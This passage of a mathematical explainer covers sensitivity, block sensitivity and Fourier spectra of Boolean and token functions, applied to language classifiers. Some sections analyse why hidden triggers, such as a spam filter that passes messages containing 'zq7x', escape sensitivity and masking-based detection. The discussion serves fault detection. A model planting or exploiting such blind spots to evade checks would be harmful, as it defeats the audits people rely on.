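Flipping a bit has no direct equivalent for tokens, because each position has thousands of possible replacements. If a position counts as sensitive whenever at least one replacement changes the output, a large vocabulary makes too many positions sensitive. For example, a classifier that outputs 1 if a text contains "refund" would have sensitivity 20 on every 20-token text without that word, since replacing any token with "refund" changes the output.

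A finer measure replaces the token at one position at random, keeps all the others, and takes the variance of the output. If X is the resulting random text, then

s(f, x) = Σᵢ Var( f(X) | Xⱼ = xⱼ for all j ≠ i ).

If the outputs are −1 and 1 and a share q of the replacements gives one label, the variance is 4q(1 − q). It is 0 when all replacements give the same label and 1 when they are evenly split. With uniformly random bits, each sensitive position has q = 1/2 and adds 1 to the sum, so the total is again the number of single-bit flips that change the output.

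In the "refund" example, a uniformly random token is "refund" with probability 1/50,000, so each position adds about 0.00008 and the sensitivity of the whole text is 0.0016 instead of 20. *Decision trees and influences of variables over product probability spaces* defines both kinds of influence and notes that the first can be much larger than the second.

However, uniform replacement is a poor model of language because most random tokens turn a sentence into nonsense. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, let the context determine which replacements are likely. If a language model fills the gap in "I would like a ___ for these shoes" with "refund" 30% of the time, the position adds 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84 to the sensitivity.

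### Replacing groups of words

Hahn and colleagues take a distribution Π over strings that should resemble the real inputs of the task, and a function f with outputs between −1 and 1. For a set P of positions in a text x, the subset sensitivity is

s(f, x, P) = Var( f(X) | X has the same length as x and agrees with x outside P ),

where X follows Π. This is the variance of the output when plausible words fill the positions in P.

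The paper illustrates this with two film reviews. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the replacements for "gorgeous" were words such as "brilliant", "stylish" and "charming". The sentiment score stayed at +1 for all of them, so the subset sensitivity was 0. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the replacements for "funny" included "honest", which gave a score of +1, and "bleak", which gave −1. The subset sensitivity was 0.58.

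Block sensitivity then splits the text into groups that do not overlap and looks for the split with the highest total:

bs(f, x) = max over all partitions P₁, …, Pₖ of the positions of Σᵢ s(f, x, Pᵢ).

The average block sensitivity of a task is the mean of bs(f, x) over texts drawn from Π.

Groups matter in language because words depend on each other. In the first review, two positive adjectives make the third almost certain to be positive, so replacing a single adjective has little effect. Replacing a longer stretch can produce a negative sentence such as "a farce of ideas squanders this movie". The first review has a block sensitivity of 0.93, from one sensitive group, and the second has 1.88, from three. The second review's label can change if "bleak" replaces "funny", if "movies" replaces "behavior", or if the beginning becomes "Not a funny story, just".

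The values are not whole numbers because this version weights each group by how often plausible replacements change the output. It therefore differs from the classical definition even on bits. In Rubinstein's function at the all-zero string, a random pair of bits is 11 with probability 1/4, so each pair adds 4 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.75. The 50 pairs add up to 37.5, compared with 50 under the classical definition.

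Using groups also makes the measure less dependent on the unit of text. Splitting words into smaller pieces can't lower block sensitivity, because all the pieces of a word can still change as one group. Edit distance, however, depends on how the text is split, as the misspelling of "delicious" showed.

### A bound for simple classifiers

Many older text classifiers look at one small window of the text at a time and average the results. Hahn and colleagues prove that such a classifier has limited block sensitivity however long the text is. The classifier has the form

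f(x) = h( average of the window vectors ),

where each window covers k tokens, no window vector is longer than C, and h is a function with Lipschitz constant L that turns the average into a score. Then

bs(f, x) ≤ 2L²C²k².

The proof begins with a group P of |P| tokens. Each token lies in at most k windows, so replacing the group affects at most k|P| of them. Two different replacements therefore give averages that differ by at most 2Ck|P|/n, and scores that differ by at most L times as much. The variance of a random quantity is half the expected squared difference between two independent draws, so

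s(f, x, P) ≤ ½ (2LCk|P|/n)² = 2L²C²k²|P|²/n².

The last step sums over the groups of a partition. Their sizes sum to n, so the sum of their squared sizes is at most n². The n² cancels, so the bound no longer depends on the length of the text.

A classifier that averages word embeddings has k = 1, so with L = C = 1 its block sensitivity is at most 2. With windows of three words and the same constants, the upper bound is 18. The result also applies to logistic regression on short word sequences and to convolutional networks that average their windows.

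The bound is of little use for the final label if a threshold follows the score. On 101 bits, MAJORITY is the average of the bits followed by a cut-off at 0. To rise from −1 to 1 as the average goes from −1/101 to 1/101, h needs a Lipschitz constant of 101, and the bound becomes 2 × 101² = 20,402. Simple classifiers can therefore have high sensitivity if h is steep enough. The bound restricts classifiers with moderate constants, and a trained network's constants can be well above 1.

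Hahn and colleagues also trained long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) on functions of up to 15 bits. LSTMs read a text token by token and can compute functions of any sensitivity, including PARITY. The networks learned low-sensitivity functions perfectly, but after 100,000 training steps they still did little better than chance on high-sensitivity ones. Transformers also have trouble learning PARITY, although some settings of their weights can compute it.

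### The study of 15 tasks

If simple models favour low sensitivity, they should do worse on tasks whose correct labels are highly sensitive. Hahn and colleagues tested this on 15 language tasks, including judging the sentiment or subjectivity of short texts, grammatical analysis, and the tasks of GLUE, a benchmark designed to require real language understanding.

A text of n tokens has 2^n groups of tokens, which makes computing block sensitivity exactly impossible for most texts. For most tasks, the study considered at most 8n + 256 groups, mainly runs of one to eight adjacent tokens and combinations of larger segments. For a 20-token text, that is at most 416 groups out of about a million. XLNet, a 2019 language model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text, produced 10 replacements for each group. For most tasks, RoBERTa then scored the resulting texts in place of the target function. The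 study did this for at least 150 examples per task.

Leaving out groups can only lower the maximum, which biases the estimate of block sensitivity downward. For 20 short film reviews, Hahn and colleagues also tried every possible group. The average rose from 1.35 to 1.59, but the two sets of values correlated at 0.95, so the ranking of the reviews hardly changed. The small samples bias the estimate upward, because ten replacements give a noisy estimate of the variance, and searching for the partition with the highest total favours groups whose variance came out too high by chance.

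The sentiment task SST-2 had low block sensitivity, like the other simple classification tasks, where most values were below 3. Block sensitivity was among the highest for RTE, in which a classifier decides whether the first of two texts implies the second. In one example, the first text reports that Steve Jobs resigned from Apple after attacks by its executives, and the second says that he worked for Apple. The models identified five separate groups of words, and replacing any one of them could reverse the answer. For example, replacing "Steve Jobs" with another name in the first text breaks the implication, and so does replacing "Apple" with "Google" in the second.

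Text length does not explain the difference, although longer texts can contain more groups. In simple classification tasks, block sensitivity rose with length only for very short sentences and then levelled off. Within SST-2, block sensitivity was higher for sentences that mixed positive and negative phrases, and length had no significant effect.

The study compared tasks with models using error reduction, the share of mistakes that a model avoids compared with always giving the most common label. The table shows how error reduction correlates with average block sensitivity across tasks.

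| Model | How it reads a text | Correlation with error reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of embeddings | averages the word vectors, ignoring order | −0.71 |
| BiLSTM | reads the words in both directions, without pretraining | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | transformer pretrained on a large amount of text | −0.05 |

The two simpler models did worse on tasks with higher sensitivity, as the theory predicts. A second language model, u-PMLM, gave similar correlations of −0.66, −0.76 and −0.07. Hahn and colleagues conclude that pretraining made it possible to learn sensitive functions from modest amounts of task data.

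The result for RoBERTa needs some caution because the model was close to or above estimated human performance on all GLUE tasks, which left less variation for sensitivity to explain. Within SST-2, where the study could compare individual sentences, RoBERTa still made more mistakes on sentences with higher sensitivity.

The correlations show which tasks needed pretraining when XLNet and RoBERTa were current. Those models are far weaker than today's language models, so the correlations don't show which tasks are hard now. No one seems to have repeated the estimate for the same tasks with current models. Later research has applied sensitivity to other tasks. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) uses it for a graph search task in which changing one target token in the question changes the whole answer.

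### A sensitive target and a brittle model

The 2021 study by Hahn and colleagues tries to measure the sensitivity of the target function, which gives the correct label for each text. High sensitivity means that the correct label changes at many plausible neighbours of a text, so a model with high sensitivity on RTE may be right. The study distinguishes this from adversarial brittleness, in which a model's prediction changes although the correct label does not. A sensitive target creates opportunities for a different error, in which the correct label changes and the model's prediction does not.

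Other papers on language models use "sensitivity" to mean a model's brittleness. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, propose an index of prompt sensitivity, which measures how much a model's responses vary when the wording of a prompt changes but its intent does not. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) measured how often models changed their answers to multiple-choice questions when the options were reordered or relabeled. Larger models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, changed their answers more often on subjects where they were less accurate. The correct answer stayed the same throughout, so these figures measure false jumps and can't serve as newer estimates of block sensitivity.

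### What plausible replacements leave out

Weighting replacements by plausibility can hide faults that only implausible text triggers. Suppose a spam filter labels most messages correctly but passes any message that contains the meaningless token "zq7x". A language model would almost never produce this token, so replacing any group of words in a spam message without it almost never adds it. The fault therefore has almost no effect on the block sensitivity.

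The same happens in a spam message that does contain "zq7x". If the token stays in place, the filter passes every variant. If a replacement removes it, the filter labels nearly every variant as spam, provided that enough of the message remains to identify it as spam. In both cases the variance is close to 0 because it measures only how much the variants' labels differ from each other, not whether they differ from the original label. Counting the individual replacements that change the label gives a very different result, since nearly any other token in place of "zq7x" would change it.

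Sampling makes such cases even harder to find. If the language model generates the harmful token once in 10,000 times, ten samples will miss it 99.9% of the time.

Hahn and colleagues chose this weighting deliberately, arguing that unlikely inputs, such as "a boring, witty, seductive movie", may have no effect on how hard it is to represent a function accurately on average. The weighting is reasonable for comparing the difficulty of tasks, but it makes the measure unsuitable for studying rare failures or inputs that an attacker chooses.

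Requiring equal length also excludes some neighbours. "The film is not worth seeing" is not a neighbour of "The film is worth seeing", because it is one word longer. Replacement can make the sentence negative only by changing existing words, as in "The film is not good".

### A model in place of the target

The estimate also depends on RoBERTa giving the right labels. The task will appear too sensitive if RoBERTa's label changes after a replacement that does not affect the correct label, and too smooth if RoBERTa's label stays the same after a replacement that does.

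Hahn and colleagues tested this by asking people to label the variants in the groups that had produced the highest total, for 60 texts from SST-2 and 30 from RTE. Block sensitivities computed from these labels correlated with RoBERTa's at 0.85 on SST-2 and 0.91 on RTE. The human values for RTE were lower than RoBERTa's, which suggests that RoBERTa sometimes changed its label when it should not have, but RTE remained clearly more sensitive than SST-2. Participants also judged that 11% to 18% of the variants XLNet generated made no sense.

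Models chose which groups to replace in that test, but in a second experiment, 30 people rewrote texts themselves. They looked for as many separate places as possible where a change would reverse the label, and received a bonus for each place after the first. They found more places in RTE than in SST-2, even though they could edit only the first of the two texts in RTE. They also tended to find more in texts with a higher estimated block sensitivity.

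A weak model is a poor substitute for the target. When Hahn and colleagues used the BiLSTM in place of RoBERTa, it gave every RTE example a block sensitivity of about 0.5. The BiLSTM did no better than chance on this task, and its output hardly responded to the changes that matter. On SST-2, the BiLSTM's estimates correlated at 0.36 with RoBERTa's for sentences that it labelled correctly, and showed no significant correlation for the others. A low estimate can therefore mean either that the task is smooth or that the substitute misses the same jumps as the model under test.

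## Frequency on strings

On bit strings, the counterpart of steepness is sensitivity, which is defined by single-bit flips. Frequency also has a counterpart defined by these flips. An exact formula connects sensitivity and frequency, but a function can have the highest possible sensitivity at one string and almost no energy at any frequency.

### Products of bits as waves

Write each bit as 1 or −1, with −1 in place of 0. For any set S of positions, multiply the bits in S together. The result is always 1 or −1, and these products play the role of waves. Every function f on strings of n bits is a sum of them in exactly one way, as *Analysis of Boolean Functions* proves:

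f(x) = Σ f̂(S) · (product of the bits of x in S).

The sum runs over all 2^n sets of positions, including the empty set, which contributes a constant. The number f̂(S) is the Fourier coefficient of S.

The frequency of a wave is the number of bits in S. Flipping a bit in S reverses the wave's sign, and flipping any other bit leaves it unchanged. So at every string, a wave of frequency k has the opposite sign at exactly k of the string's n neighbours. The degree of f is the highest frequency among the waves with non-zero coefficients.

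Ranking the waves by the size of S is a choice. Walsh introduced them in the 1920s as functions on the interval from 0 to 1, with the bits as binary digits. With 20 bits, the first digit then changes once across the interval, and the last digit changes about a million times. According to O'Donnell (2021), Bonami and Kiener seem to have been the first to rank the waves by the number of bits, in the late 1960s. Their ranking treats all positions alike, so the first and last digits both have frequency 1.

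### A two-bit AND by hand

The coefficient of a wave is the average, over all strings, of f times the wave. The table shows this calculation for AND and the wave x₁x₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | AND | x₁x₂ | AND times x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column averages 1/2. The same steps give 1/2 for x₁, 1/2 for x₂ and −1/2 for the constant, so

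AND(x₁, x₂) = −1/2 + x₁/2 + x₂/2 + x₁x₂/2.

At (1, 1) this is −1/2 + 3/2 = 1, and at (−1, −1) it is −1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = −1.

*Binary Mechanisms under Privacy-Preserving Noise* (2023) gives the coefficients 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2 for a function that outputs −1 only when both bits are −1, which is OR in the notation used here. These coefficients differ from those of AND only in sign, so their squares are equal.

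### Energy and average sensitivity

The squared coefficient f̂(S)² is the energy of f on S. The product of two different waves is another wave, which is 1 on half of the strings and −1 on the other half, so it averages to 0. When we square the expansion and average it over all strings, only the squares of its terms remain, so the energies add up to the average of f², which is 1 if every output is 1 or −1.

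The energy at frequency 0 is the square of the mean output, and the energy at all other frequencies adds up to the variance. If a share p of the outputs is 1 and the others are −1, the variance is 4p(1 − p). AND on two bits has energy 1/4 at frequency 0, 1/2 at frequency 1 and 1/4 at frequency 2. The last two add up to 3/4, which is 4p(1 − p) for p = 1/4.

Average sensitivity is the sum of the energies, each multiplied by its frequency:

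average sensitivity = Σ |S| · f̂(S)².

This holds because flipping bit i changes the sign of every wave that contains i and leaves the others unchanged, so f changes by twice the sum of the terms that contain i. The average squared change, divided by 4, is therefore the total energy of the waves that contain i. Summing over all positions counts each wave's energy once for every bit in the wave. For AND, the formula gives 1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = 1, the same as counting flips.

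MAJORITY on three bits is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. It has energy 3/4 at frequency 1 and 1/4 at frequency 3, which gives an average sensitivity of 1.5. (*Analysis of Boolean Functions* lists the two energies as one half each, but the squares of its own coefficients give 3/4 and 1/4.) On very long strings, about 64% of the energy of MAJORITY is at frequency 1, 11% at frequency 3 and 5% at frequency 5. The rest is in a long tail of higher frequencies, which is why the average sensitivity keeps growing with string length and reaches 8 at 101 bits.

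Dividing the average sensitivity by the variance gives the mean frequency of the non-constant waves, weighted by energy. This mean lies between 1 and n for every non-constant function. It does not depend on scale, because doubling all outputs multiplies both the average sensitivity and the variance by four.

At 101 bits, MAJORITY has about 800 times the average sensitivity of MEAN, the average of the bits. Dividing a function's average sensitivity by its total energy gives its mean frequency, which is 8 for MAJORITY and 1 for MEAN, since all of MEAN's energy is at frequency 1. The threshold therefore raises the frequency eightfold. The remaining factor of about 100 comes only from MAJORITY's larger outputs, as MEAN's total energy is just 1/101.

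### Noise as a low-pass filter

A low-pass filter lets slow waves through and weakens fast ones. Random noise does this to functions on bit strings. The noise keeps each bit of x with probability ρ and otherwise replaces it with the result of a fair coin toss, so at ρ = 0.9 each bit flips with probability 5%. On average, a noisy bit equals ρ times the original bit. The noise acts on each bit independently, so a product of k bits averages ρ^k times its original value. Averaging f over noisy copies of x therefore multiplies the coefficient of every set of size k by ρ^k. With ρ = 0.9, a wave of frequency 1 keeps 90% of its height and a wave of frequency 20 keeps 12%.

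The noise stability of f is the average of f(x) · f(y), where x is a random string and y its noisy copy. It equals

Σ ρ^|S| · f̂(S)².

If the outputs are 1 and −1, noise changes the output with probability (1 − stability)/2. At ρ = 0.9, this probability is 5% for FIRST, about 14% for MAJORITY on long strings, and 44% for PARITY on 20 bits. The certificates from random deletions rely on similar averaging.

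### Huang's theorem

On bit strings, a function with outputs of 1 and −1 cannot contain a fast wave, however faint, without being sensitive somewhere. Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, proved that

degree ≤ (maximum sensitivity)².

If no string has more than three flips that change the output, the expansion has no wave of more than nine bits, even on strings of a thousand bits.

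The short proof starts with the case where the product of all n bits has a non-zero coefficient. This coefficient is the average of f times the product, so f times the product takes one of its two values on more than half of the strings. If two strings in this group are neighbours, their products have opposite signs, so flipping the bit where they differ must change f. It remains to show that some string in the group has at least √n neighbours in it. Gotsman and Linial discovered this connection in 1992, but the claim about neighbours remained to be proved.

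Huang proved it with a matrix that has a row and a column for every string. An entry is 1 or −1 if its two strings are neighbours and 0 otherwise. He chose the signs so that the square of the matrix is n times the identity matrix. Half of the matrix's eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches certain vectors) are then √n, and the other half are −√n. Removing the rows and columns of fewer than half of the strings leaves a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is still at least √n. That eigenvalue cannot exceed the largest number of non-zero entries in a row, which is the most neighbours any remaining string has within the group.

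If the degree d is less than n, some wave of d bits has a non-zero coefficient. We can fix all the other bits and apply the same argument to those d bits.

The bound cannot be improved in general. For example, the function that splits 100 bits into ten groups of ten and outputs 1 exactly when every group contains a 1 has maximum sensitivity 10 and degree 100. In the other direction, earlier work by Tal shows that block sensitivity, and therefore maximum sensitivity, is at most the square of the degree. Combining the two results shows that block sensitivity is at most the fourth power of maximum sensitivity, which is Huang's bound for the original conjecture.

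The theorem concerns whether a fast wave is present, not how much energy it has. A coefficient of two millionths can give a function degree 20. Low average sensitivity does not limit the degree either, because the theorem requires low sensitivity at every string.

High degree also does not imply high sensitivity for scores. PARITY on 20 bits, multiplied by 0.01, still has degree 20, but no flip changes the score by more than 0.02, and the sensitivity is 0.002 at every string. A reward model could contain such a high-degree component without being steep anywhere.

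### The one-string function

Let f be 1 on one particular string a of 20 bits and −1 on the other 1,048,575. Like AND, f can be expanded directly. The product of the twenty factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2 is 1 at a and 0 everywhere else, so f is twice this product minus 1. Multiplying out gives every non-empty set of positions a coefficient of ±2/2^20, or about ±0.0000019.

At the special string, all 1,048,575 non-constant terms are positive and add up to almost 2, the height of the jump. At any other string, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. Similarly, a narrow spike on the real line is made of waves of every frequency that peak together at one point.

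All 20 flips change the output at the special string, so the maximum sensitivity is 20, the same as PARITY's. One flip changes the output at each of the special string's 20 neighbours, and none does at any other string. The average sensitivity is therefore (20 + 20)/2^20, or about 0.000038. O'Donnell gives the general formula n · 2^(1−n) for AND on n bits, which is the one-string function for the string of all ones.

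The variance is also tiny, about 4/2^20. Dividing the average sensitivity by the variance gives a mean frequency of 10, the same as for a random function, whose output at each string is set by a coin toss. Moving to a neighbouring string changes a random function's output with probability one half, so its average sensitivity is about 10 and its variance is about 1.

| Function on 20 bits | Maximum sensitivity | Average sensitivity | Variance | Mean frequency |
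|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PARITY | 20 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Random function | 19 or 20, almost always | about 10 | about 1 | about 10 |
| One-string function | 20 | 0.000038 | 0.0000038 | about 10 |

PARITY has all its energy at frequency 20. About 74% of the non-constant energy of the one-string function lies between frequencies 8 and 12, because most sets of positions are about that size.

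Being sharp somewhere and being high-frequency are therefore different properties. PARITY has both. The one-string function is as sharp as possible at one string, but whether it is high-frequency depends on normalisation. It is almost constant and much smoother than FIRST when measured by total energy, but as rough as random noise when measured by mean frequency. The scaled-down PARITY has the highest possible frequency but is not sharp anywhere.

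*Oded Schramm's contributions to noise sensitivity*, a 2010 survey, uses a definition that doesn't capture this difference. It calls a sequence of functions on longer and longer strings noise-sensitive if the energy at every fixed frequency above 0 shrinks to zero. PARITY qualifies because its energy moves to ever higher frequencies. The one-string function also qualifies, but only because its total energy shrinks to zero.

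Failures on bit strings also have a minimum mean frequency, which rises as they get rarer, whatever pattern they form. Let α be the share of strings with the rarer output. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* gives a lower bound of 2α · log₂(1/α) for the average sensitivity. Dividing by the variance, which is at most 4α, gives a mean frequency of at least half of log₂(1/α). That is about 5 for a failure on one string in a thousand and about 10 for one in a million.

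Whether a mean frequency counts as high depends on the length of the strings. If a failure occurs whenever 20 particular bits have particular values, its mean frequency is 10 on strings of any length. A random function also has a mean frequency of 10 on 20-bit strings, but on 1,000-bit strings it has a mean frequency of 500, so the failure's frequency is low by comparison.

Noise stability shows the same split between average and local behaviour. With ρ = 0.9, noise changes the output of the one-string function for about one random string in 800,000, but 64% of the time when it starts from the special string. More generally, the bound on small sets in the same lecture notes implies that if a set contains one string in a million, noise at this level moves a member out of it at least half the time.

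The choice of which function to normalise also matters. Suppose the target is FIRST, and a model matches it on every string but one. The model's average sensitivity is 1.00003 and its mean frequency is about 1, so we can't detect the mistake from either. The error, the model minus the target, is nonzero only at that string, and its mean frequency is 10. But we need the correct labels to compute the error's spectrum.

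### Larger vocabularies

Tokens have no sign, so we cannot multiply them together. The Efron–Stein decomposition, also called the Hoeffding decomposition, keeps the sets of positions and replaces the products with more general functions. It writes f as a sum of parts f_S, one for each set S of positions. Each part depends only on the tokens at the positions in S, and it averages to 0 if we redraw any one of those tokens at random. *Sharp Thresholds for Monotone Non Boolean Functions and Social Choice Theory* (2010) gives the formula

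f_S(x) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) · E[ f(X) | X agrees with x on S′ ],

where the sum runs over all subsets S′ of S, and X is a random text with independent tokens. The part for the empty set is the overall mean. The part for a single position is the average of f given the token there, minus the mean. The part for a pair is whatever the two tokens add jointly, after we subtract the mean and both single effects.

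The frequency of a part is now the number of positions that interact in it. *Satisfiability of Ordering CSPs Above Average* (2015) defines the degree as the size of the largest set whose part is not zero. On uniformly random bits, each part is a coefficient times its wave, so frequency and degree mean the same as before. Average sensitivity, defined through random replacements, is still the sum of frequency times energy over all parts.

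One example is a function on two-token texts that is 1 for "not good" and 0 for every other text. If the vocabulary has ten tokens and all texts are equally likely, the function's mean is 0.01 and its variance is 0.0099. When the first token is "not", the average rises to 0.1. The part for the first position is therefore 0.09 when the token is "not" and −0.01 otherwise, and its energy is 0.0009. The second position contributes the same amount, which leaves 0.0081 for the pair, or 82% of the variance. With 50,000 tokens, the pair's share rises to 99.996%, because a text that starts with "not" then has only a 1 in 50,000 chance of being "not good".

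On random texts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a filter for the single word "refund" has about 99.98% of its variance at frequency 1. By contrast, the one-string function on the same texts has a mean frequency of 19.9996. On bits, its mean frequency was about 10, like that of a random function. With the larger vocabulary, both functions have nearly all their variance at frequency 20, where PARITY has its variance on bits.

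The theorem on degree and maximum sensitivity carries over only in a weaker form. *On Induced Subgraphs of the Hamming Graph* (Dong, 2019) extends the question about neighbours to larger alphabets and shows that the number one can guarantee is at most √n, rounded up. The theorem for bits still applies if we give each of 50,000 tokens a 16-bit code. If no text has more than s positions where some replacement changes the label, then no coded text has more than 16s sensitive bits, and the degree is at most (16s)² = 256s². Even for s = 1, this bound rules out nothing in texts of up to 256 tokens.

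A more practical difficulty is that the energies add up to the variance only if the tokens are independent. In real text, "Hong" nearly determines the next word, so an effect can't be divided uniquely among "Hong", "Kong" and the pair. Measuring a spectrum exactly as defined requires inputs whose parts vary independently.

### Spectra of language models under masking

Masking creates such inputs from a single text. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) keeps some of the text's words and replaces the rest with a marker for an unknown word. A text of n words has 2^n masked versions, one for each string of n bits, so the model's score is a function on those strings. For film reviews, the score measures how strongly DistilBERT, a small transformer, favours the label "positive". For questions, it measures how likely a Llama model with 3 billion parameters is to produce the answer it gave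 to the full text.

In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the negative words "never" and "fails" combine to express praise. A sum of separate effects for each word cannot represent this interaction, but a wave of frequency 2 can.

To learn the spectrum of a review of about 200 words, *SPEX* queries the model with 31,488 masked versions. It selects the masks with an error-correcting code, a telecommunications method for recovering a message from a noisy signal. Here, the message is the set of positions in a large coefficient. Kang and colleagues then used 10,000 random masks to test how much of the variation in the score the recovered waves explained.

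They also fitted simpler models that use all waves up to a given frequency. Waves are uncorrelated under random masks, so the share of the variation that each fit explains estimates the share of the energy up to that frequency. The estimates are probably somewhat low, because each fit uses a limited sample of masks. In HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the masks hide whole sentences.

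| Texts | Frequency 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 84% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Film reviews, 16–31 words | 75% | 93% | 98% | not fitted |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 38% | 63% | 77% | 84% |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 49% | 66% | 72% | not fitted |

For comparison, a random function on 15 bits has less than 6% of its energy at frequencies 1 to 4. Sentiment under masking is therefore very low-degree. Question answering is somewhat less so, as expected if an answer depends on several sentences at once.

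The spectra of longer texts are sparse, meaning that a few waves explain much of the variation. For reviews of 128 to 255 words, *SPEX* explained 82% of the variation with an average of 114 coefficients. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, it explained 71% with 82 coefficients, fewer than the number of words. Fits with frequency 1 alone explained 63% and 59%, respectively.

The unexplained 29% for the longest reviews could consist of many small coefficients or of high frequencies. The results in *SPEX* don't show which, because its settings limit the recovered waves to roughly five words. Kang and colleagues chose this limit because most of the waves they found involved fewer words, but the experiment would not have found many larger ones.

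*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needed about a tenth as many queries. It masks words at random, fits many small decision trees to the scores, and computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set of trees on film reviews of 256 to 512 words and on image captions.

The saving is possible because when a group of words had one of the largest coefficients, the groups left after dropping one word usually did too. This held for over 80% of the smaller groups in 20 examples from the two tasks. Decision trees suit this pattern because they add one word at a time. They would fail on PARITY, where no group smaller than the full set of bits has any effect.

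Such spectra can help explain a known error. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. That one change reverses the sensible answer, but the model missed the jump and still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. One of the largest coefficients pushing toward the wrong answer belonged to a wave of frequency 4 on "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", all words from the familiar puzzle.

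Masking can also reveal a short trigger that plausible replacements miss. For example, the spam filter passes any message containing "zq7x", and random masks remove that token half of the time. If the remaining words are enough to identify the message as spam, the score differs sharply between masks that keep "zq7x" and masks that remove it, so the token gets a large coefficient at frequency 1.

But the message must already contain the trigger. Masking only removes words, so the spectrum of an ordinary spam message is the same whether or not the filter has this fault.

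Long triggers are hard to find. If a fault requires 20 particular words, only one random mask in 1,048,576 keeps them all, so a test of 10,000 masks has about a 1% chance of including one that does. Like the one-string function, the fault has its energy spread over about a million tiny coefficients. A fit with 200 coefficients leaves these out and loses almost no accuracy. The full text is only one of the 2^n masked versions, so a fit can explain nearly all the variation and still be wrong about the text people read.

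The scores in these experiments are also continuous, whereas a classifier applies a threshold to its score to produce a label. The label can have a much higher degree than the score. On 101 bits, for example, MEAN has degree 1, but MAJORITY, its thresholded version, has degree 101. Neither *SPEX* nor *ProxySPEX* measured the spectra of labels.

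## Distance between token embeddings

Edit distance weights every substitution equally, so replacing "good" with "great" counts as much as replacing it with "bad". But nearly every language model first turns each token into a vector, and some of these vectors are closer together than others.

### From a table of vectors to slopes

The vectors come from the embedding table, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. In the base version of BERT, a transformer from 2018, a row has 768 numbers, so a text of 20 tokens becomes a list of 15,360 numbers. If e(t) is the row for token t, the model's score is

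f(t₁, …, tₙ) = F( e(t₁), …, e(tₙ) ),

where F stands for everything that the model does after the lookup. F accepts any list of 15,360 numbers, including lists that match no text.

Since F is a function of real numbers, the usual notions of smoothness apply to it again. Its gradient gives its slope in each of the 15,360 directions, and its Lipschitz constant is the gradient's greatest length. The gradient measures how F changes when a word's vector shifts slightly, not when one word is swapped for another. F also has frequencies in the ordinary sense.

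The usual distance between two texts of equal length compares them position by position:

d(s, t) = √( Σᵢ |e(sᵢ) − e(tᵢ)|² ).

### Good, great and bad

Suppose a sentiment classifier scores "The film is good" at 0.90, "The film is great" at 0.92 and "The film is bad" at 0.10. Suppose the vector for "good" is 0.6 away from the one for "great" and 0.7 from the one for "bad". The texts differ only in that word, so these are also the distances between the texts.

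| "good" becomes | Edits | Embedding distance | Score change | Change per edit | Change per unit of embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 1 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| "bad" | 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.14 |

The second replacement is 40 times as steep as the first per edit and 34 times as steep in embedding space, but only because the score changes more. Embedding distance would make a real difference only if opposites were far apart in the embedding table. If "bad" were at a distance of 8, for example, the slope would be 0.1.

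These distances are invented, but words with opposite meanings plausibly do lie close together. Language models learn their embeddings by predicting words from the surrounding text, and "good" and "bad" fit many of the same gaps, such as "The food was ___". In that case, a classifier with limited steepness cannot match a large difference between the correct scores of sentences that differ only in those words. If the correct scores of the two sentences are 0.8 apart, the (D − Kd)/2 bound implies that a classifier with Lipschitz constant 0.5 would be off by at least (0.8 − 0.35)/2 = 0.225 on one of them.

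### Inserting one token

Adding "Honestly" to the front of a 20-token text moves every original token one place to the right. The position-by-position distance requires equal lengths, so suppose a padding token fills the end of the shorter text. All 21 positions may then differ. If the two vectors at each position are 1 apart, the distance between the texts is √21, or about 4.6, although the edit distance is 1.

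If this insertion wrongly changes the score by 0.8, the slope is 0.8 per edit but only 0.17 per unit of embedding distance. In a text of 400 tokens, the same change would have a slope of 0.04 per unit of embedding distance. The error therefore looks less sharp in longer texts, although the edit and the change in score are the same.

The distance also depends on where the new token and the padding go. Inserting "not" before the last word changes only two positions, which gives a distance of √2, or about 1.4. If the padding goes at the front, adding "Honestly" to the start of the sentence replaces one padding token and leaves the rest in place, so the distance is 1 instead of 4.6.

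Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, use two other distances for very long inputs. One treats each text as a cloud of vectors with a total mass of 1 and measures how far mass has to move to turn one cloud into the other. Adding a token to a 20-token text moves about 1/21 of the mass, so if that mass travels a distance of 1, the clouds are at most √(1/21), or about 0.22, apart. Because this distance ignores order, it is 0 between "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog". The other distance attaches a position to each vector and doesn't let mass move between positions. If two texts have different amounts of mass at some position, as happens when their lengths differ, the distance between them is infinite.

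LipsLev's edit distance for vectors avoids both problems. It takes the order of the tokens into account, and inserting a vector adds only that vector's norm to the distance.

### Ordinary frequency and the spectral bias

With embeddings, the frequencies on bit strings can be compared with ordinary ones. Write bits as 0 and 1, and let each bit be its own embedding, a single number. The function

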